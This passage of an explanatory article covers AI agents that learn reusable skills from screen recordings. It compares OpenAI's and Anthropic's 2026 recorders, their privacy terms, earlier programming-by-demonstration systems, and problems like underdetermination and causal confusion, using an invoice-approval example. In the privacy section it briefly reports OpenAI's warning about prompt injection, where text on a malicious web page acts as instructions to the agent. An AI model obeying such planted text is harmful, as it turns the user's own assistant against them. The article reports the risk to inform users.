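# Learning by demonstration for AI agents: from screen recordings to reusable workflows, and how reliably they generalise

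## Teaching an assistant by showing it a task

Learning by demonstration is a way to automate computer work. A person performs a task once while software records it, and an AI model turns the recording into a procedure that can run again with different inputs. Researchers have worked on the idea since the 1970s under the name programming by demonstration. It reached users of the big AI assistants in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a feature called Record & Replay. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed a month later with Record a skill.

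For example, a clerk might approve supplier invoices each month. She opens a folder of PDFs, reads the order number and amount on the first invoice, finds the matching purchase order in the company's accounting program and compares the two amounts. If they agree, she picks a cost centre from a menu, presses Approve and adds a line to a spreadsheet. If they don't, she doesn't approve the invoice and writes to the colleague who placed the order. She can do all this with little thought, but explaining it to somebody else is harder because she would have to remember that freight charges go to a different cost centre and that one supplier prints the order number in the footer.

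Suppose the clerk processes one invoice with a recorder running. This is the *demonstration*. The recorder saves a *trace*, an ordered record of her clicks, keystrokes and scrolls, with their times and images of the screen. In a step called *induction*, a model reads the trace and writes a reusable procedure, the *learned workflow*. OpenAI and Anthropic both save the learned workflow as a *skill*, a text file of instructions that an agent reads before it acts. Next month a model, the *executor*, reads the skill and processes the new invoices. In these products the executor is typically a *computer-use agent*, an AI model that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Most of the difficulty is in induction, because one approved invoice is consistent with many different rules about which invoices to approve.

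A macro simply stores clicks and keystrokes and plays them back in the same order at the same positions. A macro of the clerk's March work would type the March order number again in April, and if the accounting window had moved, it would click whatever was at the old position. A skill holds an instruction such as "look up the order number printed on the invoice", and the executor has to find the right field. OpenAI's use of the word "replay" blurs this difference. According to *Record & Replay*, OpenAI's guide to the feature, the agent takes the skill as context for a new task and can use any tools it has at that moment, including browser actions and plugins, so its clicks in April may differ from those recorded in March.

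People also record demonstrations in bulk to train a model's weights. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications, with some 55 hours of video. The aim is to make the model better at using software in general, rather than to teach it a particular clerk's procedure.

### Earlier systems

Programming by demonstration goes back to Pygmalion, which David Canfield Smith built for his 1975 doctoral thesis at Stanford. The programmer worked through an example using on-screen icons that held real values, and Pygmalion saved the operations as a program. Eager, which Allen Cypher developed at Apple and presented in 1991, had no record button. It ran in the background of HyperCard, Apple's program for making stacks of linked cards, and monitored the user's actions for repetition. When it found a pattern, it highlighted the item it predicted the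 user would click next. After seeing a few correct predictions, the user could let Eager finish the task. CoScripter, which a group at IBM's Almaden laboratory built in the later 2000s, recorded actions in the Firefox browser as lines of near-English ("click the Search button") and put the scripts on a shared wiki, where colleagues could read, correct and run them. It took values that differ from person to person, such as phone numbers, from a small database that each user kept.

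Companies mostly encountered recorders through robotic process automation (RPA), in which software "robots" operate office programs. Vendors such as UiPath and Automation Anywhere include recorders in their development tools. For each step, the recorder typically stores a selector, which describes the control by its window, type and name. A selector is more likely than a screen position to still work after the window moves. A developer then replaces the recording's fixed values with variables, adds branches for exceptions, and repairs the robot when someone redesigns a form. In RPA, a specialist generalised the recording, whereas in 2026 products a language model proposes the general procedure and a clerk checks it.

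### OpenAI's Record & Replay

According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI launched Record & Replay on 18 June 2026 in the Mac app for Codex, its agent for software development. The user opens the Plugins page and picks "Record a skill" from a menu (Anthropic later used the same words for its own feature). The app then offers a prompt, which the user can edit before sending. OpenAI advises users to state their goal before they start and to say which inputs may vary, so the clerk would write that the folder of invoices changes every month and that the spreadsheet stays the same.

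Codex then asks for permission to record, and the clerk approves when she is ready. Codex captures what OpenAI describes as "the actions and window content needed to learn the workflow". She stops the recording from the menu bar or an on-screen overlay, or by telling Codex that she has finished. The guide mentions neither a time limit nor a microphone. Users add explanations as text before or after the recording.

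Next, Codex inspects the capture and drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. For the invoices, verification might mean checking that each one has the status "approved" in the accounting program and its own line in the spreadsheet. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* describes the result as an "inspectable, editable skill", and the user can ask Codex to refine it. OpenAI recommends doing so for hidden preferences: naming conventions, default field values and the points where the user made a decision. The guide doesn't require users to review the skill before using it, so a clerk in a hurry could skip this step. To run the workflow in April, the clerk opens a new thread, asks for the skill and supplies that month's values.

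OpenAI recommends the feature for work that is repetitive, depends on personal preferences, or is easier to show than to describe. Its examples are filing an expense, booking a parking space, creating a correctly configured issue in a tracker, publishing a video and downloading a recurring report. The steps should be stable and the criteria for success clear. The demonstration should be short but complete, use realistic inputs, and end when the task ends. Invoice approval meets most of these conditions, but the clerk has to use her judgement when an invoice is mismatched, and a short recording may not include such a case.

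Outside testing has been light so far. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* describes a hands-on trial and is enthusiastic about how easy it is to make a skill, but it doesn't report how many replays succeeded. Its precautions are more useful. Several of its sample prompts tell the assistant to wait for approval before it sends, publishes or moves anything, and the writer keeps the first few replays small when files are involved, because a misplaced file is harder to fix than a wrong entry in a form. Approving an invoice by mistake is worse than either error if the payment follows automatically.

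Record & Replay works only on macOS and only where Computer Use, the function that lets the agent operate other programs, is available and switched on. An employer that disables Computer Use in its managed settings also disables the recorder. OpenAI did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland at launch. Tom's Guide found that it has since been added to ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office tasks. OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October 2026 list no other change to the feature and no end to the regional exclusion.

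### Anthropic's Record a skill

On 21 July 2026, *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026) reported that Anthropic's version was rolling out to paying subscribers. It is part of Cowork, the section of the Claude desktop app where Claude carries out tasks. The biggest difference from OpenAI's product is the voice track. In its announcement, reproduced in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Watch A Video And Learn Your Job*, Anthropic told users to record the screen and "talk through it as you go".

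Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes the procedure. On first use, the app needs macOS permission to track the mouse and keyboard and to record the screen. The clerk starts recording from Cowork or from the page that lists her skills, with the microphone on or muted, and works as usual while an on-screen bar counts the steps. She has about ten minutes. A countdown appears near the end, and when it reaches zero the app sends what it has captured, as if she had pressed Done. At her pace, she can process a handful of invoices in that time but nowhere near a month's worth, so she would do well to choose which ones to show. A sensible choice would be one invoice that matches its order and one that doesn't.

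Narration can supply what the screen leaves out, such as why a user skips a step or how she chooses between two options, to use Anthropic's examples. When the clerk closes an invoice without approving it, the trace shows only that the window closed. If she says aloud that the supplier has charged more than the order allows, the model also has the reason. But narration that only describes the clicks repeats what is already in the trace. In the discussion under OpenAI's announcement, one forum user pointed out that spoken explanations often amount to "I click here, and then there", which is hard for both people and AI to follow.

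After the clerk presses Done, Claude reviews the recording and proposes a skill on a card. If the recording overlaps with a skill she already has, the card proposes changes to that skill instead of a new file. She can save or dismiss the proposal, and nothing enters her list of skills until she decides. Her review of the proposal is a firmer step than in OpenAI's guide, but the skill's text stays hidden until she expands it, so she could save the skill without reading any of it.

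Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not break the draft down into parts, but every Claude skill, recorded or handwritten, starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions. Claude uses the description to decide when to use the skill, so if it said only "processes documents", Claude might use the invoice workflow on the wrong occasion or miss the right one. Anthropic's advice for all skills is to solve one specific, repeatable task, include examples of inputs and outputs, and try several prompts that should trigger the skill. Sood mentions reports, spreadsheets and file organisation as the recurring work Anthropic has in mind.

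In August 2026 the feature was available only in Cowork on a Mac, and only on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A clerk at a company with an Enterprise plan would have had to write her skill by hand.

Neither company's guide has a figure for how often a recorded skill works on its next run.

### Computer History, a recorder that stays on

Both of these recorders start only when someone presses a button. Computer History, which OpenAI released for the Mac on 13 August 2026, keeps running once the user has turned it on. tbreak reported that it logs clicks, keystrokes, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps through macOS's accessibility system, which gives other software, such as screen readers for blind users, access to on-screen controls. It takes no screenshots, records no sound and leaves out private browsing. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an earlier research preview of the same name,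 in which background agents generated memories from images of the screen.

Computer History turns the log into a timeline and a set of written memories, so a user can ask for the planning document she had open yesterday. In an announcement quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT could also use this history to "suggest skills and automations based on how you use your computer".

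Continuous logging is close to Eager's design of 1991 and has similar strengths and weaknesses. By the end of the month, a log may hold forty invoice approvals. Comparing them would show which values change and which stay the same, which a single recording cannot do. But the clerk never marked where the task begins and ends or explained her reasons aloud, and the log has no picture of the invoice she was reading when she decided not to approve it. A deliberate recording has fewer examples but much better information about each.

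The feature is off by default and requires ChatGPT's memory function. OpenAI offers it to Pro, Business and Enterprise users, with an administrator's consent required on the Business and Enterprise plans. On 20 August OpenAI extended it to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to the release notes, a Pro user in Berlin can now have her activity logged all day, but the recorder she would start and stop herself still has no announced release date there.

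### Privacy and retention

The terms differ most on what each maker keeps. The table draws on the guides from OpenAI and Anthropic. For Computer History, it draws on OpenAI's statements as reported by Help Net Security (*ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*), IT Brief Australia and Zahn (2026, *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe*).

| | Record & Replay | Record a skill | Computer History |
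|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the maker's servers | No statement in the guide | Screen video, clicks, typing and any speech | Event files, for writing the memories |
| Kept from the recording | No statement in the guide | Screenshots, until the user deletes the task; no video or audio | Event files on the Mac for up to 48 hours; memory files until the user deletes them |
| Kept on the maker's servers | No statement in the guide | No video or audio | No event files after processing, unless the law requires it |
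| Use in training models | No statement in the guide | No statement in the guide | Event files: no. Memories that enter a later chat: possibly, depending on the user's data controls |

The blanks under Record & Replay leave open how much OpenAI keeps. Its general data terms presumably apply, but the feature's own guide doesn't specify how long recordings are kept. An employer who wants to know how long a recording of its accounts will exist would have to ask OpenAI.

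Anthropic's terms are clearer, but deleting a task does not delete the skill made from it. The screenshots are stored in the Cowork task, where the user can view them by opening the step with the recorded demonstration, and deleting the task deletes them. The skill is stored in her list of skills, and she has to delete it there. If the model has copied a supplier's name or an account number into the skill's instructions, that information will remain after she deletes the task, and anyone she shares the skill with will receive it too.

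Both companies tell users to keep passwords and sensitive data out of a recording. Anthropic warns that the recorder captures everything on the screen during the session, along with anything the user says, and advises closing other files and conversations first. OpenAI asks for realistic inputs without sensitive data, which is difficult for an invoice clerk because a realistic invoice includes bank details and negotiated prices. The cleanest solution is to record the task with a made-up supplier in a test copy of the accounting program, if the company has one.

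Computer History avoids pictures of the invoice but collects far more over time. Users can choose which apps and websites it includes, pause it, inspect the timeline, and clear the last ten minutes, the last hour, the last day or everything. The memory files are unencrypted plain text, and OpenAI warns that other programs under the same macOS account may be able to read them, as Help Net Security reported. OpenAI also warns of prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page or in a document acts as an instruction to the model. If the user visits a malicious site, ChatGPT or Codex might follow instructions written there. The log can also contain other people's words, and in *Using your computer and browser*, OpenAI asks users to pause collection during sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed to it.

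## What a recording shows and what has to be inferred

A recording of the invoice clerk at work can contain four kinds of evidence: video of the screen, a log of her clicks and keystrokes, the accessibility tree, and anything she says aloud. The accessibility tree is the operating system's structured list of the controls on the screen, with their names and roles. Each kind of evidence captures things the others miss, but even all four together may not contain the rule she is following, which the model that writes the skill then has to infer.

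### Four channels of evidence

Suppose the clerk presses Approve next to an invoice from a supplier called Acme. Each channel holds something different about that click.

| Channel | What it might hold | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Input events | A left click at a certain screen position, 41 seconds into the recording | Which control was at that position |
| Screen video | The pointer on a button in Acme's row, then a change of status to "approved" | Which of the many visible figures mattered to her |
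| Accessibility tree | A button named "Approve" | Anything the accounting program doesn't describe to the operating system |
| Narration | "This one's fine, the amounts match" | Anything she doesn't think to mention |

The input log is the crudest of these. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes an excerpt of the raw log from its open-source recorder. In it, opening a Word document appears as a left click at position (491, 224), a release, a double-click at the same position and another release, each with a time and the name of the active window. Typing "github" into a search box produces a separate press and release for every letter. The software first cleans up the log by merging the letters into one typing action, dropping the stray single click before each double-click, and applying any Backspaces so that only the final text remains.

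The position of a click doesn't show what the user clicked on, so ShowUI-Aloha takes two images from the video for each cleaned action, one of the full screen and one close-up with a red X where the user clicked. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, then describes the step in words. This needs no special support from the program being recorded, but the model has to recognise each control from its appearance, and many office programs have rows of small icons that look alike.

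The accessibility tree can supply the control's name directly. The recorder in *Work2Skill* (2026), a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and four partner institutions, puts clicks, keystrokes and video on a common timeline and matches each click to a control by its position and timing. Some applications describe their controls far more fully than others, and the recorder's snapshots of the tree may not coincide with the click. Video fills some of these gaps because it captures menus that open and close between two stored images. The channels seem to complement one another, since *Work2Skill*'s skills worked less well when the researchers withheld the images, the control descriptions or the key logs.

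### What no channel shows

Before she approves an invoice, the clerk checks by eye that its amount matches the purchase order. The video shows both documents open for a few seconds, and the input log shows a pause, which could also mean that she was reading an email on her phone. If the model misses the comparison, it will write a skill that opens both documents and then approves the invoice even if the amounts differ. That skill still fits the recording, because the amounts matched that day.

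A recording also doesn't show why the person did what they did. *Work2Skill* gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit her reimbursement without specifying which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach or what to check before sending. A demonstration shows which portal she used and which receipts she attached this time, but not why she left out, for example, a taxi receipt.

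A recording also shows only the branches of a workflow that the user followed. If every invoice matched its order that day, the recording doesn't show that she would have messaged the colleague who placed the order about a mismatch. It also doesn't show why she left something undone. If she leaves three invoices unapproved, she may have rejected them, postponed them or left them for somebody else, and the recording looks the same in each case.

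### One approval, five rules

As an example, the table lists the invoices that the accounting program displays in two successive months, in the order they appear.

| Row | November | December |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Borg, €620, due 20 Nov | Acme, €1,300, due 28 Dec |
| 2 | Cato, €980, due 25 Nov | Borg, €450, due 12 Dec |
| 3 | Acme, €412, due 14 Nov | Cato, €700, due 22 Dec |
| 4 | Dale, €700, due 30 Nov | Dale, €300, due 24 Dec |

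The clerk records herself in November and approves only the Acme invoice. At least five rules fit what she did: approve the invoice in the third row, the invoice from Acme, the invoice with the smallest amount, any invoice under €500, or the invoice with the earliest due date. The November recording gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over another, and in December they all give different results.

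| Rule | Invoices to approve in December |
|---|---|
| Approve the third row | Cato |
| Approve the supplier Acme | Acme |
| Approve the smallest amount | Dale |
| Approve every invoice under €500 | Borg and Dale |
| Approve the earliest due date | Borg |

Philosophers and computer scientists call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence isn't enough to tell which of several explanations is true. Here, an agent that took the supplier's name as the reason for approval would approve an invoice more than three times the size of the one the clerk approved.

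Suppose she gives a second demonstration in December and approves only Borg. The third-row rule would have selected Cato, the supplier rule would have selected Acme, which was available, and the smallest-amount rule would have selected Dale. The €500 rule would have selected both Borg and Dale. Only the earliest due date fits both months.

This result assumes that she left Dale out on purpose and that the true rule was on the list. If she stopped recording after Borg because the phone rang, the €500 rule is still possible. "Approve invoices due before the 15th of the month" and "approve amounts between €400 and €500" were not on the list, but they also fit both demonstrations. Adding them to the original five rules leaves three possible rules instead of one.

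### How SMARTedit searched the possible rules

A *version space* is the set of candidate rules that agree with every example so far. All five rules in the table are in the version space after November, but only one is left after December. Each new example can remove rules but never add them. While more than one rule remains, a program can apply each of them to a new case and collect the answers, as in the December table.

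*Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) describes SMARTedit, a working text editor based on this idea. A user edited the first item or two by hand, for example by adding numbers to a shopping list, and SMARTedit learned to do the rest. It treated each edit as a function that turns one state of the editor into the next, where a state consists of the text, cursor position, clipboard and current selection. It learned by finding all the functions that produce the observed change.

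There are too many possible editing programs to list one by one, so Lau and colleagues used three operations to build large version spaces out of small ones.

- A *union* pools alternatives. A cursor movement might go to a certain row and column or to the next occurrence of some text, so SMARTedit keeps both families of rules.
- A *join* combines rules into pairs or longer sequences, such as a rule for the row with a rule for the column, or one editing action with the next. If the parts don't constrain each other, the program can store them separately. Ten row rules and ten column rules then take up twenty entries instead of a hundred pairs.
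- A *transform* adapts a general-purpose set of rules, such as simple functions on whole numbers, to a particular use, such as row numbers.

SMARTedit can also store some sets of rules compactly. For rules that search for a piece of text, it keeps only the shortest and the longest text that still fit, since those two determine everything in between.

One SMARTedit example is deleting all the comments from a web page's source code, which begin with `<!--`. The user moves the cursor to the first comment and deletes it. After this one demonstration, SMARTedit's candidates for the cursor movement include going to row 4 and column 21, going forward 42 characters, stopping after the word "sample", stopping after "ample", and stopping before `<!--`. Its first guess, with a probability of 36%, is to stop after "ample", because that happened to precede the first comment. This is wrong, so the user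 asks for another guess and gets the right one, at 26%. Her correction eliminates the candidates that don't fit the second comment, and SMARTedit's guess for the third comment is correct, with a probability of 93%.

The first guess was wrong because the designers had assumed that search texts of exactly five characters were most likely, which favoured "ample" over the four-character `<!--`. Any learner that acts before the examples rule out all but one interpretation needs some preference like this, and the preference can be wrong.

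Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 editing tasks. Nine needed one demonstration, nine needed two, and the rest needed between three and nineteen. In one of the single-demonstration tasks, the user also had to indicate when an inner loop should end. One of the researchers, an experienced user, gave the demonstrations, so these figures are probably close to the best case.

The task that took nineteen examples involved reformatting an array of numbers. Two demonstrations were enough to learn a program that handled the next sixteen items correctly. The nineteenth item was the first to cross a row boundary in the array, and two rules that had given the same results on every earlier item now gave different ones. Three demonstrations would have been enough if the user had shown that item earlier.

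A standard bound from learning theory, which Lau and colleagues cite, makes the same point from the other side. It gives the number of examples *m* that guarantees a good rule when the examples come up at random:

m > (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the risk she accepts that the learned rule's error rate exceeds ε. For the five invoice rules, an error rate of 10% and a risk of 5%, the bound is 10 × (1.61 + 3.00), or just over 46, so she would need 47 months of invoices for the guarantee. Two months were enough in the example because December's list happened to separate all five rules, but the guarantee also has to cover long runs of months in which several rules agree.

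### Parameters, loops, conditions and mistakes

Underdetermination affects every value the clerk types, as well as the choice of invoice. Each value could be a *parameter*, which should change from run to run, or a *constant*, which should stay as she recorded it. Lau and colleagues use the example of a user who opens a new file called expenses.doc and may want that file every time, or whichever file is newest. Similarly, in SMARTedit, a move from row 5 to row 6 could mean "go to row 6" or "go down one row".

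A value that the clerk types and that also appears on the invoice is probably a parameter, but the match doesn't always settle where the value comes from. Suppose she enters €412 in her spreadsheet, and that figure is on both the invoice and the purchase order. As long as the two agree, it doesn't matter which one the skill gives as the source. The first time the supplier adds freight to the invoice, they will differ and the spreadsheet may be wrong. The source of a cost centre that she picks from a menu is harder to infer, because nothing on the screen may show whether it is set by supplier, by type of purchase or for the whole company.

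When a user records a loop, the system has to infer where each repetition begins and ends. If she records five actions, she may have shown one round of five steps, or one round of three steps and the start of the next. SMARTedit can keep both possibilities open until a sixth action helps to decide between them. But it can't learn when to stop an inner loop, so it repeats the steps until the user intervenes. In a trial with six computer science students, the failures came on the task with an inner loop. Only one student completed it as intended (another found a way round it), because the students assumed that SMARTedit would work out when to stop. The clerk's skill also needs a stopping point, which could be the last invoice in the folder or the last one due this month.

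SMARTedit had no conditional statements, so a rule such as "approve if the amounts agree" was not among its candidates, and it could not have learned one from any number of invoices. A written skill can express any condition that fits into a sentence, but the model still needs some evidence that the condition exists.

The effect of a mistake depends on when the user notices it. SMARTedit compares the state before and after an action and ignores the keystrokes in between, so a typing error that the user corrects at once has no effect, nor does a cursor that goes too far and comes back. Completing a wrong action does much more damage. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) looks back on three programming-by-demonstration (PBD) systems that she helped to build, and reports that a single mistaken example could leave SMARTedit with no consistent rule. The user then had to start again, usually without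 understanding why. Early versions of Sheepdog, a system that learned Windows repairs from recordings of experts, treated everything on the screen as part of the task and failed if an instant message popped up.

A language model should handle the instant message better, since it can recognise a chat window as a distraction. It has no similar clue when the clerk picks the wrong cost centre and never corrects it, because a wrong choice from the menu looks the same as a right one. *Work2Skill* reduced this problem by reviewing its recordings and discarding any that left out key steps or ended in the wrong state, but a clerk who records a skill between meetings has nobody to do this for her.

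### Cues that only accompany the action

A learner can also pick up a cue that has nothing to do with the person's reasons. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a neural network that learns to drive by imitating recordings of a human. The recordings show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the human's braking very well because the two always occur together in the recordings. It fails when it drives the car itself, because the light comes on only after the car brakes, leaving the network no cue to brake for a pedestrian.

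*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner performs worse with more information because some of that information accompanies the expert's action without causing it. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in simple control problems and Atari games by showing the learner the previous action as well as the current state. In Pong, the learner that saw the previous action was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but scored lower when it played the game. They also cite earlier research on simulated driving, in which a learner that knew the car's recent path had about twice as many collisions as one that didn't.

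Their game and control tests are somewhat artificial. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these tests used simplified environments with a misleading cue added on purpose. But it considers one version of the problem widespread, in which a learner that can see a history of observations tends to repeat the previous action.

Office software often displays traces of what a user has just done, and a system learning from a recording can mistake them for the reason for the user's next action. Suppose the accounting program marks every opened invoice "Viewed". The clerk opens Acme's invoice, reads it and approves it. In the screen image just before she clicks to approve it, Acme's is the only invoice marked "Viewed". A skill with the rule "approve viewed invoices" would fit the recording without error. In December, the executor might use that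 rule and approve nothing, because nobody has opened an invoice yet, or approve all four, because a colleague has looked through them.

De Haan and colleagues trained networks on many demonstrations, whereas a language model writes a skill from one recording without any training on it. Their measurements therefore don't apply to language models, and a language model probably wouldn't treat "Viewed" as a reason to pay someone. Their warning about testing is still relevant. A false cue is present throughout the recording, so checking a draft skill against that recording cannot expose it, and the test has to change something in the situation.

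Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues make such changes deliberately in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023). Their algorithm varies a system's starting state to find features that don't influence the expert's actions, then hides those features from the learner. They applied it to two simulated control problems, not to accounting tasks, but the clerk can use the same idea. Before a second recording, she could sort the list by another column and open all four invoices. If she then approves the same invoice, neither its row nor the word "Viewed" can explain her choice.

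### Do language models already know what people mean?

A more optimistic view is that a language model can infer what the user was trying to do because it was trained on a great deal of text about how people work. SMARTedit had no such knowledge of the world. An independent blog article on OpenAI's feature, *Record and Replay*, similarly argues that macro recorders failed because they captured the mechanism of a task, and that the new product at least has the conditions to succeed because it captures the intent. Some of these claims hold up better than others.

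Something outside the recording has to choose between the rules that fit it, and general knowledge can help. SMARTedit's preference for five-character texts served this purpose, but a language model's estimates of what is likely are a far better guide. A language model would reject "approve the third row" almost immediately, because hardly anyone approves invoices by their position in a list.

The argument also depends on the model being able to infer what people usually mean, which it often can for common tasks. In an example from ShowUI-Aloha, the user clicks the search bar and types "github", and the model describes the goal as finding and possibly opening GitHub Desktop, a program for managing code, as almost any observer would. Saving a file under a new name or attaching a receipt to an expense claim has a similarly obvious purpose, so a single demonstration of such tasks may well be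 enough.

The weak point is the assumption that this user wants what people usually want. In the November list, general knowledge makes "pay the third row" and "pay the smallest amount" unlikely rules, but three others remain plausible. Companies commonly pay the most urgent invoice first, let junior staff approve small amounts up to a limit, and assign certain suppliers to certain clerks. These rules lead to different payments in December, and a more capable model could not tell which one this company follows unless it could look the answer up, for example in the company's written approval policy.

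*UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent of the same name, describes how routine work depends on a user's own templates, naming conventions, file organisation and output formats. People leave these out of their instructions because writing them all down can take as long as doing the job. An agent may then fill the gaps differently each time, so it succeeds once and fails on the same request later.

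In the same report, one demonstration raised the agent's rate of complete success on 33 long office tasks from 17.2% to 35.4%. This suggests that a recording could supply a lot that the agent's general knowledge left out. But the demonstrations were successful runs by a stronger agent on exactly the same tasks. They may have helped by showing the agent how to operate the software as well as by revealing conventions, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

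Finally, the argument holds only if the model notices when it doesn't know something. ShowUI-Aloha has the model fill in four fields for every step: what is on the screen, what the user is thinking, what the action is, and what should happen next. What the user is thinking is a guess, but it is written as confidently as the observations. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agent completed its tasks, which doesn't show whether those guesses were right. SMARTedit also always made a prediction, even from weak evidence, but it displayed the probability. A line in a skill such as "approve invoices under €500" doesn't show the clerk that two other rules fitted equally well.

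The optimistic argument is therefore strong for actions with a conventional purpose but weak for decisions that depend on local policy. A model can probably infer unaided that the clerk copies the order number to look up the order, but it can't infer that freight goes to a different cost centre.

### Narration, second examples and questions

The easiest remedy is for the user to give her reasons while she works. If the clerk says "I'm doing Acme because it's due first", she eliminates the other four rules in a few seconds, without waiting for December. A remark that gives no reason, such as "This one's fine", doesn't eliminate any of them. Narration is most useful when she makes a decision, but an experienced person may have nothing to say then because the decision has become automatic. She may also give only part of the reason, mentioning the due date but not that she had already compared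 the amounts.

The clerk could also point to the due date by clicking on it just before she presses Approve. McDaniel, another researcher in programming by demonstration, proposed that users give the computer hints like this by selecting the important data at key moments. Clicking takes less effort than explaining her decision, and it adds a click to the input log where there would otherwise be only a pause.

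A second example helps most if it differs from the first in a relevant way, as a mismatched invoice does from a matching one. The clerk could demonstrate it on an old list in a test copy of the program instead of waiting for a suitable month. But Lau reports that users are rarely willing to give more than a handful of examples, and the participants in the SMARTedit trial didn't want to demonstrate more than one or two rounds.

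A learner that can identify where it is uncertain can ask the expert about those cases, and De Haan and colleagues developed a procedure for doing this in their driving and game-playing problems. They train one network to represent many candidate rules, each relying on a different subset of the available cues. They then ask the expert what she would do in the situations where the candidates disagree most. They skip cases where all the candidates agree, because the answers wouldn't help the learner choose between them. They report needing far fewer questions than DAgger, an earlier method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the learner gets into.

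In the invoice example, one question can identify the clerk's rule. The two demonstrations left three possibilities: she approves the invoice with the earliest due date, any invoice due before the 15th, or any invoice for between €400 and €500. An assistant could ask which she would approve if two invoices arrived in January, one for €600 due on the 3rd and one for €800 due on the 9th. She would approve only the first under the earliest-date rule, both under the 15th rule, and neither under the amount rule. A question about a concrete case is also easier to answer than "What is your approval policy?", because she may never have put her policy into words.

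SUGILITE, which Toby Li, Amos Azaria and Brad Myers presented in 2017, combined speech with demonstration on Android phones. A user might ask it to order a cappuccino, then demonstrate how in a coffee shop's app. SUGILITE matched the word "cappuccino" in the request to the item she tapped, treated the drink as a parameter, and took the other drinks on the menu as possible values, so one demonstration could cover the whole menu. Its successor, PUMICE, from 2019, handled conditions. If the user said that she wanted an iced drink when it was hot, PUMICE prompted her to define "hot", and she could give a threshold temperature and show where to look up the current one. This is close to what the clerk needs for "if the amounts agree", which doesn't specify whether amounts that differ by two cents agree.

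Questions also take time, and Lau's experience suggests that users mind this. People found SMARTedit too much trouble for quick edits they could do by hand, and some CoScripter users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the task. An assistant that asked about every cost centre and file name would soon annoy the clerk. It would do better to ask only when the possible answers lead to different payments, and to use general knowledge for harmless choices.

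Users should also be able to correct the result themselves. SMARTedit's users complained that they couldn't change a rule such as "set the font size to 12" directly and had to retrain the system with more examples. If a skill is written in plain language, the clerk can quickly replace "under €500" with "due first", provided she reads the line and notices the mistake.

When nobody is available to answer questions while the model writes the skill, *Work2Skill* tells the model to re-examine the recording's images or video around the unclear step and revise its draft. If the doubt remains, the model must write it into the skill, either as a limitation or as a condition that the executor can check on the screen. For the November recording, the skill would state that the clerk approved only Acme, that the reason is unclear, and that the executor should ask before approving anything in December.

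## The forms a learned workflow can take

After a model infers a rule from the clerk's recording, it has to save the procedure in some form. That form determines which decisions are fixed by the recording and which the executor makes again each month.

A learned workflow can take four main forms. *Recorded coordinates* are the screen positions where the user clicked. A *script that finds controls* stores a description of each control, by its name or its place in the window's structure, and uses it to find the control at run time. A *natural-language skill* consists of written instructions that an agent interprets. A *program or API call* gets the same result without the screen, through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others.

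### One approval in four forms

The table shows how each form might store the clerk's approval of Acme's invoice in November. The commands are simplified.

| Form | The approval step | Fixed at recording time | Decided at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded coordinates | `click(1180, 436)` | The position | Nothing |
| Script that finds controls | `row("Acme").button("Approve").click()` | The control's description | Where that control is now |
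| Natural-language skill | "If the invoice amount matches the purchase order, approve the invoice." | The wording | Which figures to compare, whether they match, which controls to use |
| Program or API call | `if invoice.amount == order.amount: approve(invoice.id)` | The test and the command | Which invoice and order to load, and so the result of the test |

In December, Cato's invoice is in the third row, where Acme's used to be, so the stored click would approve Cato's. Storing the position as a share of the screen doesn't solve this. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AppAgent-Claw*, describe a tool that turns desktop recordings into skills for an agent platform called OpenClaw. When it can't find a control by its appearance, it falls back on a relative position:

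relative x = (x − left edge of the monitor) / width of the monitor

A tool can store a click's horizontal position as a fraction of the screen's width. A click 1,180 pixels across a 1,920-pixel screen is stored as 0.615, and on a 2,560-pixel screen the tool would click at about 1,573 pixels. This helps when the screen size changes, but a click recorded on the third row of a list still lands on the third row, even if the intended item has moved.

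A script can find the Approve button in several ways, and the choice may determine which invoices it approves, a question the recording left open. The version in the table looks for Acme's row, so in December it would approve Acme's €1,300 invoice. A structural path such as `/html/body/table/tr[3]/td[5]/button` selects the button in the fifth cell of the third row, so the script would follow the third-row rule instead. A reviewer could easily mistake either for a technical detail. Structural paths also break easily. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025), a study of software testing, gives them as an example of code that is hard to maintain when an interface changes.

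The skill leaves far more to the executor, which has to find the invoice, identify the total, and judge whether two amounts agree if one includes freight. The API version makes the comparison in code, so "equal" has an exact meaning, and a redesigned window wouldn't affect it. But the accounting program has to offer such a command, and the company has to allow its use. The recording doesn't contain the command, so it has to come from the model's training or the documentation.

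One workflow can combine several forms. For example, an agent following a skill might run a script for one step and use the screen for the next.

### From trace to steps

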